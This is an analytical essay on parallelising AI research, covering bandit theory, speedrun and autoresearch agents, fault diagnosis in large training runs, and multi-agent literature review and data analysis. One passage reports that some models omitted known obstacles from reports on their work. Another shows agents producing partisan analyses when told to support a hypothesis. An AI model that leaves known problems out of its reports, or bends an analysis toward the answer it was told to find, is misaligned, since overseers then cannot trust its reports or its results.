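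Statisticians study this trade-off with bandit problems, named after slot machines. A gambler has T plays on several machines with unknown average payouts, and every play on a worse machine costs the difference between its average and the best one's. In the batched version, the gambler must commit to a whole round of plays before seeing any of its payouts. Perchet, Rigollet and colleagues (2016), in *Batched Bandit Problems*, proved for two machines that with M rounds the smallest loss anyone can guarantee is proportional to

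T^(1/(2 − 2^(1 − M))),

apart from logarithmic factors. *Batched Multi-armed Bandits Problem* (2019) extended the result to any fixed number of machines. For a million plays, ignoring constants and logarithms, the formula gives:

| Rounds | Exponent | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1,000,000 |
| 2 | 2/3 | 10,000 |
| 3 | 4/7 | 2,700 |
| 4 | 8/15 | 1,600 |
| No limit | 1/2 | 1,000 |

Four rounds give nearly all the benefit of reacting to every play. This works by making the first round small, which limits losses while the gambler knows little, and later rounds larger.

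The theorem assumes that all the machines are available from the start, that each keeps the same average payout, that plays are independent with noise of a known size, and that the gambler knows T. Researchers care more about finding the best option than about losses along the way. *Learning with Limited Rounds of Adaptivity* (Agarwal, Agarwal and colleagues, 2017) reached a similar conclusion for that goal. If the researcher knows the gap between the best and second-best of n options, the number of trials needed is proportional to n log n with one round and only n log log n with two.

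Researchers often can't list all their experiments in advance, because a result can suggest one that nobody had thought of. Suppose a model can be improved in ten ways, and testing each takes a 12-hour run. If the improvements are independent, a laboratory with ten machines can test them all in one 12-hour round, then check in a second round that they work together. If each improvement helps only once the one before is in place, testing them in order takes ten rounds, or five days, however many machines are available. If all ten changes are known in advance, 1,024 runs could instead test every combination in a single round, using 12,288 machine-hours rather than 120. This isn't possible if the third idea comes from studying the result of the second.

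### Improvements in the NanoGPT speedrun

The best public evidence on which of these cases is closer to real research comes from the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a 124-million-parameter language model to a fixed prediction error as fast as possible on eight GPUs. METR (2026) counted 77 records by 36 contributors between May 2024 and March 2026, which together cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speed-up.

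METR also sorted the records by where the ideas came from. Techniques that contributors took directly from papers or software libraries made training 6.7 times as fast, adapted ideas 3.0 times, and ideas invented in the contest 1.6 times. A large team could have tried most of the published techniques at the same time, so much of the early progress could probably have been made in parallel. Some of the progress had to wait for outside work. For example, one record gained 30% by adopting FlexAttention, a newly released tool for programming attention.

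Recent progress consists of many small steps. In a July analysis, METR (2026) found that training time had fallen by 57% since the 19th record, with no single contribution above 8%. Each 1% reduction took very roughly 16 hours of human work, and this rate stayed about the same throughout. We would expect this pattern from a large stock of separate improvements. However, contributors always test a change on top of the current record, so we can't tell from the history whether the same changes would have worked in a different order.

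In an ablation study, researchers remove one component at a time from a finished system and measure how much worse it gets. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, published in August, describes 153 runs in which agents based on 18 models worked without internet access on a version of the speedrun that counts training steps. The strongest agents repeated their ablations after every improvement and dropped whatever no longer helped. Kimi K3 deleted two mechanisms behind its previous record after a new normalisation made them useless. Opus 5 set a new record by retuning a setting it had already tuned, which worked because the rest of the recipe had changed.

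Fable 5 went furthest, reducing the count from 3,290 steps to 2,726, compared with 2,600 for the best human submission. When no single change helped any more, it tried pairs of changes that were each harmful alone but useful together. One late retest saved 31 steps. Forty candidate changes make 780 pairs, so testing every pair takes a lot of compute, but all the tests can run at once. Prime Intellect's examples show that some improvements depend on others, but they don't show how many do.

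### Automated experiment loops

In 2026 Andrej Karpathy released autoresearch, which gives an agent a script that trains a small language model. The agent changes the script, trains for five minutes, keeps the change if the error falls and otherwise reverts it. In the first overnight run, the agent found about 20 improvements that together cut the time needed to match GPT-2 by 11%. *Autonomous ML research loop with Red Hat OpenShift AI* (Belio, 2026) describes a 24-hour run without intervention, in which the agent did 198 experiments, kept 29 of the changes and reduced the error by 2.3%.

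The loop is sequential by design, and the agent spends most of its time waiting for training runs. SkyPilot, which makes software for running jobs on cloud machines, gave one agent 16 processors for eight hours. The agent submitted about 910 experiments, of which about 700 gave valid results, and the error fell from 1.003 to 0.974 bits per byte of text. It ran about 90 experiments an hour, compared with ten on a single processor.

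The agent also searched differently, launching waves of 10 to 13 runs, often grids such as three values of one setting by four of another. It tried six model widths in one five-minute wave and found that widening the model helped more than any earlier change to settings. It did not plan the five phases of its search in advance. For example, it tuned the wider model only after finding that width mattered. At 10 to 13 runs per wave, 700 results amount to 54 to 70 waves.

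After about 200 experiments, the SkyPilot agent had reduced the error by 2.2%, almost the same as Belio's agent after 198. This took it roughly two hours, compared with 24 for Belio's agent. Being unable to react to every result seems to have hurt its progress only a little, as the bandit theorem would suggest, although the two tests used different equipment. Over the remaining 500 results, the reduction grew by only another 0.7 percentage points.

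SkyPilot's claim of a ninefold speed-up is weaker evidence because the one-processor session it uses for comparison was simulated. The simulated session reaches the same result in 72 hours, about the time 700 experiments would take at ten an hour. A real agent with one processor might have chosen its experiments better, because it would have seen each result before planning the next.

The cloud provider VESSL published a smaller example with four rounds of four experiments. No experiment in the first round beat the starting point. The second round found a better learning rate, and the third a smaller batch size. The fourth built on the third, increased the model from eight layers to ten, and reduced the error from 0.9986 to 0.9856. In SkyPilot's first phase, however, every model with ten or more layers either crashed or did worse. Whether extra depth helps evidently depends on the other settings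 or the hardware, so a change that fails once may be worth testing again.

### More agents and more processors

Karpathy, according to Fortune (2026), wants the next version of autoresearch to resemble a research community instead of a single PhD student. Several experiments have measured what additional agents contribute. Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues at Meta tested one, four and eight agents, each with its own processor, on 30 contests from Kaggle, a site where people compete to build the most accurate model. The results in Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026), *AIRA2*, give the average percentage of human entrants that the agents outperformed:

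| Agents | 3 hours | 24 hours | 72 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41.3 | 56.8 | 63.5 |
| 4 | 56.9 | 71.2 | 76.5 |
| 8 | 59.9 | 71.8 | 76.0 |
| 8, without sharing results | 54.7 | 64.0 | 65.2 |

Four agents achieved in three hours what took one agent 24 hours. Going from four agents to eight added almost nothing, given margins of error of three to four points. Eight agents that started every attempt from scratch (a pure best-of-k search) stopped improving at about the level one agent eventually reached.

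Hambardzumyan and colleagues fitted a formula to these results. With N agents working for t hours, the score is 100g/(g + 1), where

g = 0.973 × log(2.631t + 1) × log(4.854N + 1),

with logarithms to base 10. It fits the data closely (R² = 0.98). Extended to a thousand agents working for 24 hours, it predicts a score of 87, compared with 74 for eight. But they chose a formula that approaches 100 as agents are added, so it cannot reveal whether there is a lower ceiling.

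*AutoScientists* (Gao, Fang and Zitnik, 2026) compared one agent with a team of nine on the autoresearch task. The team's agents shared results and criticised one another's proposals before running them. The team reached an error of about 0.978 in 34 experiments, whereas the single agent needed 65. The time per experiment fell by a factor of only 1.52 with two processors and 2.18 with four, because the agents' reasoning about each experiment took as long as before. By Amdahl's law, about 30% of the time per experiment is therefore sequential, which would limit the speedup to roughly 3.5 times with any number of processors. SkyPilot's agent exceeded that limit by planning a dozen runs at a time.

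*Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (Tan, Zhou and colleagues, October 2026) is the most recent test. It compared one agent with four separate agents on four tasks, giving both setups the same total budget. The four agents did better on three tasks, by 10% to 21% on average. On the fourth, which used the small language model from autoresearch, both setups reached an error of 0.980, though four agents working in parallel could get there sooner.

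A team of four agents that shared their results did best on all four tasks. Its error on the language model was 0.961, though its three runs varied a lot. Three times in each run, the agents discarded their notes and past attempts and restarted from the best version so far, so each stretch of work was an adaptive round. Restarting this way helped because agents with a long history made smaller and smaller changes.

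These loops suit problems with a quick, clear score, and even then the gains can be small. In METR's July analysis, agents had 32 processors and up to $10,000 each to improve on a recent speedrun record. The best two, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, made training 1% to 1.5% faster, equivalent to one or two human contributions. Two of the most prolific human contributors had spent only $3,000 to $4,000 each on compute for all their records. One of them told METR, "The bottleneck was ideas, not compute." Most of their time had gone on ideas that failed, and more people could share that kind of search.

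The agents in Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) did about 10,000 runs in two weeks, using 14,000 processor-hours. The better agent needed 2,930 steps, compared with a human baseline of 2,990. Fable 5's much larger gain in August suggests that a better model can help more than thousands of extra runs.

### Run time, compute and scale

A five-minute experiment allows up to twelve rounds an hour, but a 47-hour run like Wang's longest allows three a week.

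Workers also have to share the available processors. Sixteen processors can complete about 160 five-minute runs an hour, so 16 agents would get ten runs each, while 160 agents would get only one each. The laboratory researchers that Forethought interviewed guessed at a speed-up of between 2 and 20 times. They thought that AI workers could get more out of limited compute by stopping hopeless runs sooner, catching subtle bugs or concentrating on improvements that need no large experiments, such as changes to the software around a model. Sholto Douglas, then a researcher at Google DeepMind, guessed in a 2024 interview with Dwarkesh Patel that ten times the compute would make the company's Gemini programme about five times as fast, which corresponds to an exponent of 0.7 for compute.

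Small, quick experiments save time only if their results also hold for large models. Testing only the smallest models would have made Wang's noise filtering look nearly useless. Even small differences in training can change a ranking. Some of SkyPilot's processors were faster and completed 9% more training steps in the same five minutes. One learning-rate setting sometimes won on the slower processors but consistently lost on the faster ones. The agent noticed the difference in speed and began testing ideas on the slower processors, then confirming the best two or three on the faster ones.

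Some speedrun ideas transfer to larger models. The Muon optimizer, a rule for updating parameters, came out of the contest and was later used to train the large models Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5. METR warns that tricks that only work on small models probably won't transfer, and cites Gundlach and colleagues (2025), who found that the biggest efficiency gains come from methods that help more as models grow.

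Laboratories test changes in stages. Karpathy describes a swarm of agents that tune small models and "promote the most promising ideas to increasingly larger scales". Suppose a laboratory with 100 processors tests 1,000 ideas for five minutes each, one per processor, which takes 50 minutes. It then trains the best twenty for 12 hours on five processors each, and finally runs the winner on all 100 for ten days. All three stages take about ten and a half days. If ten times as many agents proposed ten times as many ideas, the first stage would take over eight hours on the same processors, and the other two would take as long as before.

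Douglas said in the same interview that every team training large models has to decide how much compute to use for research and how much for scaling up its latest successful method. He thinks laboratories must keep doing large runs to test their methods, because methods developed only in small experiments might stop working at scale. According to METR, the true performance of a new training method may not be clear until a laboratory has spent millions of dollars on compute.

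## Diagnosing failures in large training runs

After the small tests, a laboratory may commit most of its processors to one run that lasts weeks or months. A researcher can delete a failed five-minute experiment and start another, but when a run on thousands of processors goes wrong, everyone who needs the model waits while engineers look for the cause. The run also occupies the processors that the engineers would like to use for tests.

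### Faults that stop a run and faults that don't

Many faults, such as a failed processor, a broken network cable or a program crash, stop the run immediately and produce an error message. sam.onl (2026), a talk about long runs on shared supercomputers, treats failures as normal and describes how to recover by restarting the whole job, one machine or a single process. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on about 16,000 processors. Hardware caused most of them, and the usual remedy was to replace the faulty part and resume from the last checkpoint, a saved copy of the model.

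Other faults let the run continue, and often the only visible sign is in the loss, the prediction error that training is supposed to reduce. The loss normally falls slowly and unevenly. In a loss spike, it jumps, then either recovers by itself or keeps rising until the model is useless.

Hardware can also fail silently, when a chip returns a wrong number without reporting an error. The processors combine their results at every step, so one wrong number can reach every copy of the parameters. Numerical drift is slower: training programs store most numbers with few digits, and some values inside the model can grow over thousands of steps until the format can't hold them. Data faults, such as feeding the model the same text twice or shuffling it badly, don't crash the program because any text is valid input.

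Meta attributed six of its 419 interruptions to silent hardware errors, or about one every nine days, though this count includes only the errors that were detected. In its first Gemini report (2023), Google expected such errors to affect training every week or two.

### From symptom to cause

Engineers see a symptom, list possible causes, run a test whose result depends on which cause is right, revise the list, and repeat. Suppose the loss spikes at step 50,000. The text in that batch may have been unusual, a processor may have returned a wrong number, or the learning rate may be too high for this stage. The engineers load a checkpoint from just before the spike and rerun the steps on other machines. If the spike disappears, they suspect the processor. If it returns, they rerun the steps with different text, and separately with a lower learning rate. Each change may remove the spike on its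 own, because the text caused a spike only at the higher learning rate. The engineers then have to decide whether to change the text or the learning rate.

An error message usually shows which machine or line of code failed, and when. Without one, engineers have to work out where and when the problem occurred, and they may not be sure that anything is wrong. In a 2025 video about training GPT-4.5, an OpenAI staff member said of the noisy signals they watched that "you are at times reading tea leaves," according to Deciphr AI's machine-made notes on the video, *Pre-Training GPT-4.5*.

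A silent fault that is noticed late also takes a long time to repair. If a fault began at step 60,000 and someone notices it at step 100,000, fixing the program does not fix the parameters, which 40,000 steps of faulty training have damaged. The engineers may have to return to step 60,000 and repeat those steps in order.

### Searching by halving

Suppose a training program worked last month but fails today, after 1,024 changes. A tester can halve the list of possible causes with each test, much as Carlini's agents narrowed down the kernel's files. The tester first builds the program with only the first 512 changes and checks whether it fails. After ten tests, one change is left.

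Each round depends on the previous result, so a second tester can't start on round two early. But several testers can divide the list more finely in each round. With 31 testers, one tries the first 32 changes, another the first 64, and so on up to 992. The fault is absent up to some point and present after it, which leaves 32 suspects. In the second round, the testers divide those 32 the same way and find the guilty change. In general, m testers divide the suspects into m + 1 parts per round, so the number of rounds is

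log(1,024)/log(m + 1),

rounded up to a whole number.

| Testers | Rounds | Speed-up | Tests in total | Implied λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1 | 10 | |
| 3 | 5 | 2 | 15 | 0.63 |
| 31 | 2 | 5 | 62 | 0.47 |
| 1,023 | 1 | 10 | 1,023 | 0.33 |

Hiring 31 times as many testers makes the search five times as fast and uses 6.2 times as much compute. The parallelization exponent λ falls as the team grows, so an estimate from a small team would be too high for a large one.

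The method assumes that a single change causes the fault. Suppose instead that changes 200 and 700 cause it only together. The search leads to change 700, because the program fails from that point on. Removing change 700 fixes the fault, but that change may be correct and the mistake may be in change 200. To find change 200, testers have to keep change 700 in place and search the earlier 699, which takes another ten rounds for one tester or two for 31. The second search can't start until the first ends, so the number of sequential rounds doubles for a team of any size.

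Rare faults make each test unreliable. If a fault appears on average once in 1,000 steps, a test of 1,000 steps misses it 37% of the time, and a test of 3,000 steps misses it 5% of the time. A single miss sends the search into the wrong part of the list and wastes every later round. Extra machines help because ten copies running 300 steps each cover 3,000 steps in a tenth of the time, provided the fault doesn't need many consecutive steps to develop.

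The worst case is a fault that appears only at full size, because every test then needs the whole machine and the tests have to run one at a time. One person halving the list would need ten tests, whereas the plan for 31 testers would need 62, so the team would take about six times as long.

Some faults depend on the size of the run. A talk on sam.onl describes a conflict between long training runs and the rules of shared supercomputers. INCITE, a programme that allocates time on them, expects a job to use at least 20% of the machine, which is about 2,000 nodes on the Aurora supercomputer. Spreading a run over that many nodes leads to very large batches, which the talk warns can cause unstable training and a bad model. An engineer who copied the run onto a few nodes with a small batch might never see the instability.

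### Meta's OPT-175B

Meta trained OPT-175B, a language model with 175 billion parameters, on 992 processors over about two months. *OPT: Open Pre-trained Transformer Language Models* (2022) reports that hardware failures led to at least 35 manual restarts and the replacement of over 100 machines. At each manual restart, the engineers paused the run, ran diagnostic tests to find the faulty machines, removed them and resumed from the last checkpoint. Machines can be tested in parallel, since each can run its own tests, but training had to wait until the faulty ones were found and removed.

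The loss also diverged several times, meaning that it rose and did not come back down. The engineers noticed that two other readings tended to change at the same time. The numbers in the model's final layer grew sharply, and the loss scaler collapsed towards zero before a divergence. The loss scaler is a multiplier that stops small numbers from being rounded to zero, and the program reduces it when a result becomes too large to store. The engineers used both readings to choose a checkpoint from before the trouble, then restarted from it with a lower learning rate.

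The engineers also tried a simpler rule for updating the parameters, but progress stalled and they switched back. Resetting the loss scaler helped the run recover from some divergences but not others. More people could have searched the old records for warning signs at the same time. The repairs were harder to parallelize because the engineers were trying them on the main run and had to train for a while after each one to see whether the loss recovered.

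### The summation fault in GPT-4.5

OpenAI began work on GPT-4.5 about a year before the training run started. According to ZenML, a company that makes machine learning software, the team did several large test runs first and monitored many statistics besides the loss. The staff still expected bugs during the real run, and Deciphr AI quotes one of them saying that a launch without bugs is very unlikely. Failures were most frequent early on, because the hardware was new, and became much rarer later.

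During the run, the team had several unsolved faults with apparently different symptoms. OpenAI had built tools to help tell hardware faults from software faults, and staff voted on the most likely cause. The actual cause received the fewest votes. It was a bug in torch.sum, the function that adds numbers in PyTorch, the library that OpenAI and most other laboratories use to build models. Someone reading the code realised that OpenAI's program used a path through this function that most users probably never reach. An engineer fixed the bug, and the other outstanding faults disappeared too.

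Weights & Biases, which sells experiment-tracking tools, says the fault caused incorrect results without raising errors, and that these failures took extensive debugging to isolate. The fault appeared rarely but consistently, according to ZenML. People would naturally suspect new hardware or their own new code before a basic function that thousands of other programmers use every day.

If suspects are tested in parallel, it doesn't matter that the vote was wrong. Suppose there are eight suspects and each takes a day to check. One person working down the list in order of votes reaches the last suspect on the eighth day. Eight people who check one suspect each finish on the first day.

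Dividing the work by symptom would have been less useful, because all the symptoms had one cause. People assigned to separate symptoms would have been looking for the same bug, much as Carlini's sixteen agents did when they reached the Linux kernel. They could not have known this in advance, because only the repair showed that the symptoms were connected. The engineers also had to make the repair before they could confirm it, and because the fault was rare, they could be confident it was gone only after training for a good while without seeing it.

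GPT-4.5 took hundreds of people and almost all of OpenAI's effort, according to a staff member quoted by Deciphr AI. Weights & Biases reports that after GPT-4.5, OpenAI could have retrained the previous model, GPT-4, with far fewer people. Part of the difference comes from better tools, but a team repeating a run also knows where many of the faults are.

### Loss spikes in Marin's 32B model

Marin, an open project led from Stanford University, publishes its experiments as it runs them. Its 2025 retrospective on a 32-billion-parameter model describes loss spikes that the team at first tolerated because the model kept recovering. By about step 70,000, the spikes had become a serious problem. The team put tighter limits on the size of each update and skipped steps that looked abnormal, but the spikes continued.

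The team then went back to the checkpoint at step 80,000 and tried two repairs that didn't change the model's design. One was to rebuild the records the optimizer uses to decide how far to move each parameter, and the other was to switch to the Muon optimizer. Neither solved the problem. Finally, partway through the run, the team added a step to the model that rescales the numbers attention compares so that they can't grow too large. The loss jumped after this change, took about 10,000 steps to recover, and then stayed stable.

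With enough processors, Marin could have started all three repairs from the same checkpoint on the same day. Trying them in sequence saved compute and let the team put off the riskiest repair, changing the design of a half-trained model, until the milder ones had failed. More workers would not have shortened the recovery, which took 10,000 steps.

Near the end, after the team added new training data, the loss shifted again, this time because the formula that shuffled the data spread the text unevenly. The team replaced the formula and repeated that part of the run. They could hardly have found this fault at step 80,000, because the new data exposed it.

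### AI models on real training faults

OpenAI built two tests of diagnosis from its own projects. One of them, *OpenAI-Proof Q&A*, consists of 20 problems that each delayed a major project by at least a day, some of which affected the outcome of large training runs. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), the problems include unexpected drops in performance, odd readings during training and subtle coding mistakes. The model gets the code and the records of the run, must explain the cause, and is graded on a single attempt.

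The best score in that March report was 8.33%, by GPT-5.2-Codex. The best of three models OpenAI compared in April, GPT-5.3-Codex, scored 5.8%. This is the newest published score, because OpenAI dropped the test in July after a review found that some problems could not be solved under the test conditions, which made the results hard to interpret. A score of 8.33% is fewer than two problems out of 20, so the low scores are only weak evidence about what models could do. The original engineers could also start new runs to check their theories, whereas a model working from saved records may have been unable to repeat a run that had filled a large cluster.

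Models do much better on OpenAI's other test, which contains 41 real bugs from research experiments that each originally took experienced researchers hours to days to solve. GPT-5.5 scored a median of 50.5% in April and was less reliable on the bugs that had taken people longer. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports that the new model scored 78.05%, which corresponds to 32 of the 41 bugs. OpenAI expects debugging to be one of the first research skills to improve, because many cases require searching a lot of information without building anything new.

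In six of the 41 tasks, the model has to rediscover a misbehaving model or faulty training environment rather than an ordinary bug, with no hint about what to look for. Most large runs present the same difficulty. OpenAI's agents already succeed unaided in 79% of their work monitoring runs, but an agent can notice that a run is unhealthy without knowing why.

GPT-6 Astra also beat its predecessor at making a small language model train faster on one processor. OpenAI cautioned that this result doesn't show that the model can run training at the largest scale, where the hardest faults tend to appear. In November, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quoted OpenAI's judgement that GPT-6.2 Astra had reached the company's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement, which OpenAI's April report had defined as equivalent to a capable mid-career research engineer.

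Neither test measured whether several agents find a fault sooner than one. A team would depend on accurate reports from its members. OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra and the cheaper Sol were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles in reports on their work. In a search by 31 testers, an agent that reports a clean result without mentioning that its test crashed halfway could send all the others to the wrong part of the list.

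### Testing rival explanations side by side

A laboratory with thousands of agents could do much of this work in parallel. Suppose a run uses 2,000 machines and the only trace of a fault is an odd entry in one machine's log. A single reader working nonstop at five minutes per log would take almost a week to read them all. With one agent per log, the search would take five minutes, as long as the agents recognise the entry. Agents can also examine saved checkpoints in parallel. If a fault began between steps 60,000 and 100,000 and the program saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps, 40 agents could each check one checkpoint to find where the damage first appears.

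Hardware checks can be done in parallel too. Google's Gemini engineers scanned idle machines for chips that made silent errors. They also made training exactly repeatable, so they could rerun a calculation and see where the result differed.

Running small replicas in parallel speeds up the search for the change that caused a fault, if the fault appears in them. Suppose a lab has 10,000 processors and can reproduce the fault on 100. It could use 1,000 processors for ten replicas and continue the main run on the rest. Ten replicas can find one bad change among 1,024 in three rounds of tests. If the fault needs 5,000 processors to appear, the lab can run only two tests at once, and it has to stop the main run to do so.

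Agents also need to investigate different possible causes. Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so if thirty copies each chose the most likely cause, they might all overlook an unlikely one such as torch.sum. A coordinator could avoid this by assigning each agent a different cause, including the unlikely ones. Once every listed cause has an agent, extra agents help only by suggesting new causes or repeating unreliable tests.

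Diagnosis becomes sequential when one fault hides another. Suppose a run has three faults, and the second and third each become visible only after two days of training with the previous one repaired. Even if the agents found every cause instantly, the laboratory would need four days after the first repair to see the third fault, and two more to check the last repair.

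## Reading, analysing results and writing papers

After the runs finish, a researcher compares the results, checks them against other published work and writes a paper. This work needs little of the scarce compute that experiments use, so a laboratory with thousands of AI agents could assign many of them to it at once. Extra agents help a great deal with reading, but they can make the conclusions of an analysis worse.

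### Reading the literature

Two people can split a pile of papers and read independently until they compare notes. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* describes a search tool, built in 2025, that divides work in the same way. A lead agent plans the search and creates subagents, each with its own topic and context window. The subagents search the web at the same time and send back condensed findings. The lead agent combines these, decides whether to start another round, and passes the finished report to a separate agent that matches claims to sources.

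On Anthropic's own test questions, a team with Claude Opus 4 leading smaller Claude Sonnet 4 subagents did 90.2% better than Opus 4 alone. One task was to find every board member of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The team split up the task and found the answers, while the single agent searched slowly, one query at a time, and failed.

Much of the gain came from using more tokens. Agents used about four times as many as ordinary chats, and teams about 15 times as many, so a team used nearly four times as many as a single agent. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, Anthropic found that token use alone explained 80% of the variation in performance. When Kim and colleagues gave teams and single agents equal token budgets on a similar test, even the best kind of team did only slightly better than a single agent. But a single agent can't always use more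 tokens, because its context window fills up. If a paper takes 10,000 tokens, a window of 200,000 holds at most twenty papers, while five subagents can read a hundred between them.

Anthropic also measured time, which few of these studies do. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI tools, quotes a passage from the same post in which the lead agent starts three to five subagents at once and each uses at least three tools at once. This cut research time by up to 90% on complex questions. That is a tenfold speedup from nine to fifteen simultaneous searches, so in the best case the work divided almost perfectly. Early agents did worse. They created 50 subagents for simple questions, distracted one another with updates, and chose pages written to attract search engines over academic papers.

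According to Anthropic, teams of agents work well on questions that have many independent directions, involve more material than one context window holds, or require many complicated tools. They work badly when every agent needs the same context or depends on the others, which Anthropic said was true of most coding. Lyu and colleagues later found small gains in coding, which fits this view.

Anthropic's *Building agents* (October 2026) recommended that some customers use fewer subagents. Cornelißen's *Anthropic rät von Subagenten-Wildwuchs ab* (2026) describes the systems concerned, which copied a company's organisation chart, with separate subagents for invoices, shipping and returns. Each handover between subagents lost details, and one customer found a single agent about twice as fast. Literature searches still involve some handovers, though fewer. For these searches, Anthropic's *Multi-agent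 coordination patterns* (2026) suggests a shared store of findings, so that when one agent finds an important researcher, another can immediately look into that researcher's company. However, two agents may follow the same lead or keep replying to each other without making progress.

*Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (McGuire, 2026) tested AI tools against a published review of 102 articles on the Spanish plume, a weather pattern. Five tools together found 57 of the articles, and the best single tool found 42. Access to a university library helped much more than adding tools, raising the number that OpenAI's Codex found from 42 to 82. Most machine learning papers are free online, so library access should matter less in that field.

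McGuire then gave all 102 articles to three AI tools. Each tool picked out all 18 articles that discussed the Spanish plume at length, but also 40% to 79% of the 84 that only mentioned it. A person would still have had to sort through about 50 to 85 articles, so the tools removed at most half of them.

Reading is also partly sequential, because a reader who learns of a method from a citation can't look it up until they have read the citing paper. Anthropic's lead agent handles this with further rounds of searching. Adding subagents lets each round cover more sources but doesn't reduce the number of rounds.

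### Analysing the results

Twenty agents can analyse the same results at the same time because files are easy to copy. The difficult part is choosing among their conclusions.

Researchers often call a difference significant at the 5% level if chance alone would produce one at least that large less than 5% of the time. Suppose twenty analysts each test a different change to a model, and none of the changes has any effect. If the tests are independent, the best-of-k formula gives a 64% chance of at least one false finding (1 − 0.95^20). With a hundred analysts, the chance is 99.4%.

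One remedy is for each of the twenty analysts to use a significance threshold of 0.25% instead of 5%, which brings the chance of any false finding back to just under 5%. To detect a real effect as reliably as before, each test then needs about 1.9 times as many training runs with different seeds. With a thousand tests, each would need about three times as many, so the number of runs per test grows slowly. But the threshold depends on how many tests were done, and a coordinator who hears only from agents that found something won't know that number.

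The other remedy is to repeat the winning comparison with fresh runs. A false finding would pass this second test only 5% of the time. Repeating the comparison adds a sequential step, and for the largest models it may cost more than a lab will pay. But an analyst who saw only the best of Wang's three largest abstention runs would have reported a large effect.

Analysts can also disagree when they all test the same thing. *Many Analysts, One Data Set* (Silberzahn et al., 2018) gave 29 teams the same football records and asked whether referees were more likely to give red cards to players with dark skin than to players with light skin. Twenty teams found a significant effect and nine did not. The estimated odds of a red card for dark-skinned players ranged from 0.89 to 2.93 times the odds for light-skinned players. The teams adjusted for 21 different combinations of other factors, such as a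 player's position, and the data didn't show which combination was right.

In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) repeated the exercise with nearly 5,000 runs by AI agents on three datasets, including the football records. They fixed in advance which quantity to estimate and had another model audit every run. The agents still often reached opposite conclusions, even in runs that passed the audit.

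Bertran and colleagues also varied the instructions. Telling agents that a hypothesis was plausible or implausible had a modest effect, but telling them to search for the analysis that best supported it had a large one. The share of runs that supported the hypothesis was 34 to 66 percentage points higher under the most partisan instructions than under the most sceptical, depending on the dataset. The audit rejected 57% of the most partisan runs, compared with 23% of those with neutral instructions. Excluding the rejected runs narrowed the gap but did not close it. A laboratory that asks a thousand agents to support its new method will therefore probably get some favourable evidence.

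*When AI Analysts Disagree* (Gao and Xiao, 2026) repeated a finance study in which 343 researchers in 164 teams had spent about 27 person-years testing six hypotheses on the same market data. The new version used 150 Claude agents on data about one investment fund, took about 25 hours and cost $1,558. Agents that measured trading volume in dollars found that it rose 6.1% a year, while agents that measured it in shares found that it fell 4.6% a year. This choice explained 95% of the variation in their estimates.

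The agents' choices were less varied than people's. All 150 Claude agents fitted a trend line, and none used the relative-change method that 58% of the human teams had chosen, although the wording of the instructions may have encouraged this. Choices also depended on the model, as 34 of the 35 agents based on OpenAI models counted shares, compared with 60 of the 150 Claude agents. The result of a majority vote would therefore depend on which company's model the laboratory used.

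Discussing their work did not settle the agents' disagreements. After receiving written reviews from other agents, 42% changed one of their measures, but the estimates stayed about as spread out as before. Then Gao and Xiao showed every agent the five top-rated reports. For volume, 87% of the agents that had counted dollars switched to shares, and 68% of those that had counted shares switched to dollars. Gao and Xiao interpret this as imitation.

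Gao and Xiao then designed a better way to divide the work. One agent lists the choices an analyst could make. A second rules out invalid ones and fixes the statistical test before any result exists. A third writes a program that runs the remaining combinations, and a fourth checks the program. The output is the share of valid analyses that support a conclusion, so nobody has to choose a single analysis. Gao and Xiao applied this method to ten published papers, with a median cost of $56 and a median agent time of 3.2 hours per paper. For two of the papers, none of the valid analyses supported the published conclusion.

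In this design, the hundreds of analyses can run in parallel, but the four stages must run in order. The design also depends on a complete list of choices. According to *ForkSCOPE* (2026), about a third of the 1,120 choices that Bertran and colleagues recovered from their agents' work did not fit their fixed list, and at least one of those choices changed a conclusion.

Most of the data in these studies were records of the past, so nobody can collect them again. Researchers who can train a small model in ten minutes can better settle a disagreement about analysis by training another one. When a model took months to train, they are in much the same position as the finance teams, who could not collect new data.

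### Putting the findings together

After the reading and the analysis, somebody has to work out what the findings mean together. Kosmos, a system from the company Edison Scientific, tries to do all three. A scientist gives it a dataset and a goal, and it runs in cycles for up to 12 hours (Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues, 2025, *Kosmos*). In each cycle, up to ten agents read papers or analyse the data in parallel. Kosmos adds summaries of their results to a shared record, called a world model, and uses it to choose the next tasks. An average run reads 1,500 papers and executes 42,000 lines of code. Kosmos then writes three or four reports, in which every statement cites a paper or a piece of analysis.

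Independent scientists checked 102 statements from three reports, either by redoing the analysis or by looking for support in the literature. The numbers of statements in the table are calculated from the published percentages.

| Basis of the statement | Statements | Accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 55 | 85.5% |
| Published papers | 28 | 82.1% |
| Synthesis of the two | 19 | 57.9% |
| All | 102 | 79.4% |

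The synthesis figure is based on only 19 statements, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 36% to 77%. Even so, a gap this large between synthesis and the rest would occur by chance only about one time in fifty. The checkers marked a statement as refuted if their own analysis gave a different result, but analysts often disagree for good reasons, so some of those statements may have been defensible. McGuire's test also suggests a weakness in synthesis. Two experts who did not know which tool had written which review found the reviews mostly accurate but short on insight, with some exaggerated claims of consensus.

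Dividing the reading makes synthesis harder. Suppose ten agents each read ten of 100 papers, and the discovery depends on connecting two of the papers. Only 450 of the 4,950 possible pairs, or 9%, have the same reader. For the rest, the connection can be found only if both readers happen to include the right detail in their summaries, before anyone knows that it matters. For every pair to share a reader, at least 110 agents would have to read ten papers each, so each paper would have about 11 readers. Finding connections among three or more papers this way would take even more agents.

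The academic groups that worked with Kosmos estimated that a 20-cycle run did work that would have taken them about six months, roughly twice as much as a five-cycle run did. The cycles run one after another, so these estimates measure the gain from a longer run, not from more agents per cycle.
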